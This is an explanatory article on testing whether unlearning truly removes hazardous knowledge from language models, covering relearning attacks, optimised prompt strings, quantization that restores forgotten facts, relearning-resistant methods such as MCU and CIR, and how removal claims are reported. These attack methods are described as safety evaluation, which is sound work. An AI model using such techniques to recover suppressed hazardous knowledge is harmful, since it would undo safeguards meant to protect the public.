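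A follow-up post, *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, describes a check that the retraining test detects hidden knowledge. The researchers trained birthdays into one set of layers, then used gradient ascent on other layers to "unlearn" them. The birthdays must still have been in the first set, and retraining recovered them.

Facts that a model learned in fine-tuning may be easier to remove than facts from pretraining. Deeb and Roger warn that tests on fine-tuned facts may therefore overestimate how robust an unlearning method is. Models learn TOFU's facts about fictional authors in fine-tuning, so a good result on TOFU is weak evidence that a method can remove knowledge of virology learned in pretraining.

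The test is also harder to interpret when a method makes a model difficult to train. The held-out facts then stay hidden because the retraining failed, and a better training procedure might still recover them. Deeb and Roger therefore describe their test as adversarial, meaning that testers should try hard to make the retraining work rather than stop after one standard run.

### Recovery by unrelated training, and repairs that look like recovery

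Training on an unrelated subject also avoids teaching the model the answers. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* fine-tuned six models on GSM8K mathematics problems, and the table shows three of them.

| Method | WMDP biology, before → after | MMLU, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1% → 69.5% | 62.5% → 59.2% |
| NPO | 26.8% → 49.3% | 54.6% → 52.8% |
| Gradient difference | 26.4% → 54.1% | 24.9% → 54.7% |

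School mathematics contains no virology, so the RMU model must have kept nearly all its knowledge. Fine-tuning on general instructions had a similar effect on RMU in the REX experiments.

In the gradient difference row, the biology score rose for a different reason. Before the mathematics training, the model scored at about chance on both MMLU and biology. The training repaired the whole model, and the biology score rose along with the others. This shows that the unlearning had broken the model, but not how much biology knowledge it had specifically removed.

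*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found another such case, in which retraining partly repaired a collapsed model instead of restoring the targeted knowledge. Across its four base models, retraining raised accuracy on the forget set by more than five points in 16 unlearned versions. Unlearning had changed 14 of these substantially without wrecking them. Versions that unlearning had barely changed recovered essentially nothing. Testers should therefore report a general score before and after retraining, alongside the score on the forget set.

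Reading the replies also helps. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* found that only 40% (RMU) and 47% (the RMU variant) of the answers that became correct after the internal repair described earlier came with reasoning that supported them. The rest had contradictory reasoning or text that didn't support the choice. But even for questions the models answered correctly throughout, only 60 to 63% of replies had sound reasoning, so some of the incoherence was lasting damage from unlearning. The NPO model mostly wrote nonsense, whatever its score. A model that picks the right letter but can't explain why is less useful to an attacker, at least until more training repairs its writing.

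### Tests that teach the answers

Feng and colleagues argue that many tests, including some well-known ones, exaggerate how badly unlearning fails because the tests themselves put information into the model.

Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU, so it couldn't have known TOFU's invented authors. They trained it on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about some of these authors and tested it on others. Its accuracy on the other authors rose significantly. They conclude that TOFU contains patterns that let a model guess facts it has never seen. The model may also have just become better at answering multiple-choice questions. In either case, a tester who saw the same rise in an unlearned model would wrongly take it for recovered knowledge.

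Their other target is the optimised prompt. In earlier work, researchers had searched for a string of 100 tokens that, placed before any question, brought an unlearned model's accuracy on WMDP biology to nearly 55%. The model has about 32,000 possible tokens, so the string can carry

100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

Naming one of four options takes 2 bits, so the answers to 55% of about 1,300 questions take

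1,300 × 0.55 × 2 = 1,430 bits

The researchers optimised the string on fewer than ten questions, so any answers in it had to come from those questions or from the model. The calculation that the string could, in principle, contain all the answers therefore proves less than it appears to.

Feng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the test questions until it had almost memorised them, then used seven questions to optimise a string on that model. Putting the string before questions to the original model raised its accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. The string may have passed some of the answers from the trained model to the original. But the original model had not undergone unlearning, so the string may also have helped it use what it already knew.

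The objection is strongest against tests that retrain on the forget set itself, or on facts with shared patterns. It applies little to results like the one with GSM8K. Feng and colleagues themselves cite an experiment where fine-tuning on five samples from the retain set raised an RMU model's score from 29.9% to 62.4%, close to the original model's 64.4%. They accept this as a sign of weak unlearning, since five samples can hardly teach hundreds of facts.

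A control would settle most of these disputes. The tester gives the same retraining to a model that never had the knowledge and counts only the difference between the two models' gains. Suppose an unlearned model rises from 27% to 50%, while a model that never knew the facts rises from 27% to 38%. Then about 12 points are evidence of hidden knowledge, because the retraining would have produced the other 11 without it.

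Feng and colleagues also show that tests can miss hidden knowledge. Relearning tended to need fewer samples when the retraining data had the same format as the unlearning data, such as multiple-choice questions in both. A tester who retrains with a different format could therefore overestimate how much knowledge the method removed.

### Methods that resist relearning

Several groups have tried to explain why knowledge returns so easily. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, followed the internal states of Llama-3.1-8B through unlearning and retraining. They divided the states on hazardous text into directions, ordered by how much the states vary along each one. Unlearning mostly changed the few directions with the most variation, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of the change along them. Under simplifying assumptions, they derive

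share of the change reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−c × σ² × T)

where σ² is the variance along the direction, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. If c × σ² × T is 3 for a main direction, retraining reverses 95% of the change. For a direction with a hundredth of the variance, it reverses only 3%.

Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), therefore subtracts the average state and the main directions before it calculates the unlearning loss, which pushes the changes into the minor directions. Sondej and Yang's CIR applies the same idea to the weight updates. Xiao and colleagues combined both methods with older ones, including MLP Breaking, which turns the outputs of feed-forward blocks away from their original directions. They used Deeb and Roger's test. The table shows percent accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions.

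| Method | After unlearning | After retraining | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6 | not applicable | 65.1 |
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8 | 53.9 | 49.3 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 61.8 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 65.0 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 64.7 |

With the best combination, the model recovered only about a fifth of the accuracy above chance and its MMLU score barely changed, which is a large improvement on RMU. Most of the improvement came from CIR, and MCU did almost nothing when added to RMU alone. The 20.2% in the fifth row is odd because a model that has really forgotten should score about 25%. A score well below that can mean the model recognises the right answer and avoids it, though this result may be random variation.

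It is also unclear how long the resistance would last. According to the formula, more retraining reverses more of the change in every direction. But Xiao and colleagues argue that an attacker couldn't reliably rebuild the minor directions, because the updates along them average out across a batch of examples.

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports that its method prevented recovery in Zephyr-7B when an attacker retrained the model on samples from the forget set, while plain NPO was highly vulnerable. If even this attack fails, the model has become hard to train on the subject. This is valuable protection for open weights, but the old knowledge may still be there for someone who finds another way to recover it.

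Making unlearning resistant to relearning can reduce a model's general ability. *SAUL* (2026) compared methods on Zephyr-7B after tuning each one so that the model scored near 25% on WMDP. With three of the methods, the model scored between 53.5% and 54.2% on MMLU, while with one designed to resist relearning it scored 41.4%. Part of that method's resistance could come from the model being weaker in general.

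### What a claim of removal should state

Nobody can currently certify that a large language model has lost a piece of knowledge. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, notes that no standard benchmark tests unlearned models against attackers who have the weights and adapt to the method. A developer can still report results that others can check and compare. A useful claim would give:

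- the forget set, and the standard of removal that the developer tested
- the exact version tested, because compression can undo unlearning
- scores before unlearning, after unlearning and after each attempt at recovery, with the score for guessing
- general ability at the same points, to separate recovery from repair
- the attacker's access, training data, number of steps and the settings that testers tried
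- the result of the same attack on a model that never had the knowledge
- results for open questions as well as multiple choice

Test results can depend on which version of the model is tested. *Reversing unlearning with compression techniques* cites experiments from 2024 in which quantizing unlearned models to 4 bits brought back a substantial part of the forgotten knowledge. A developer who tests only the full-precision model could then release a quantized version in which more of that knowledge is accessible.

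A developer's claim might read like this (the numbers are invented): "The 4-bit model scored 27% on held-out biology questions, where guessing gives 25%. After 10,000 steps of retraining on other biology facts, at the best of five learning rates, it scored 33%. A model trained without the subject scored 31% after the same retraining." A developer who has tested the model only on the WMDP questions can accurately claim only that it scores near chance on WMDP.
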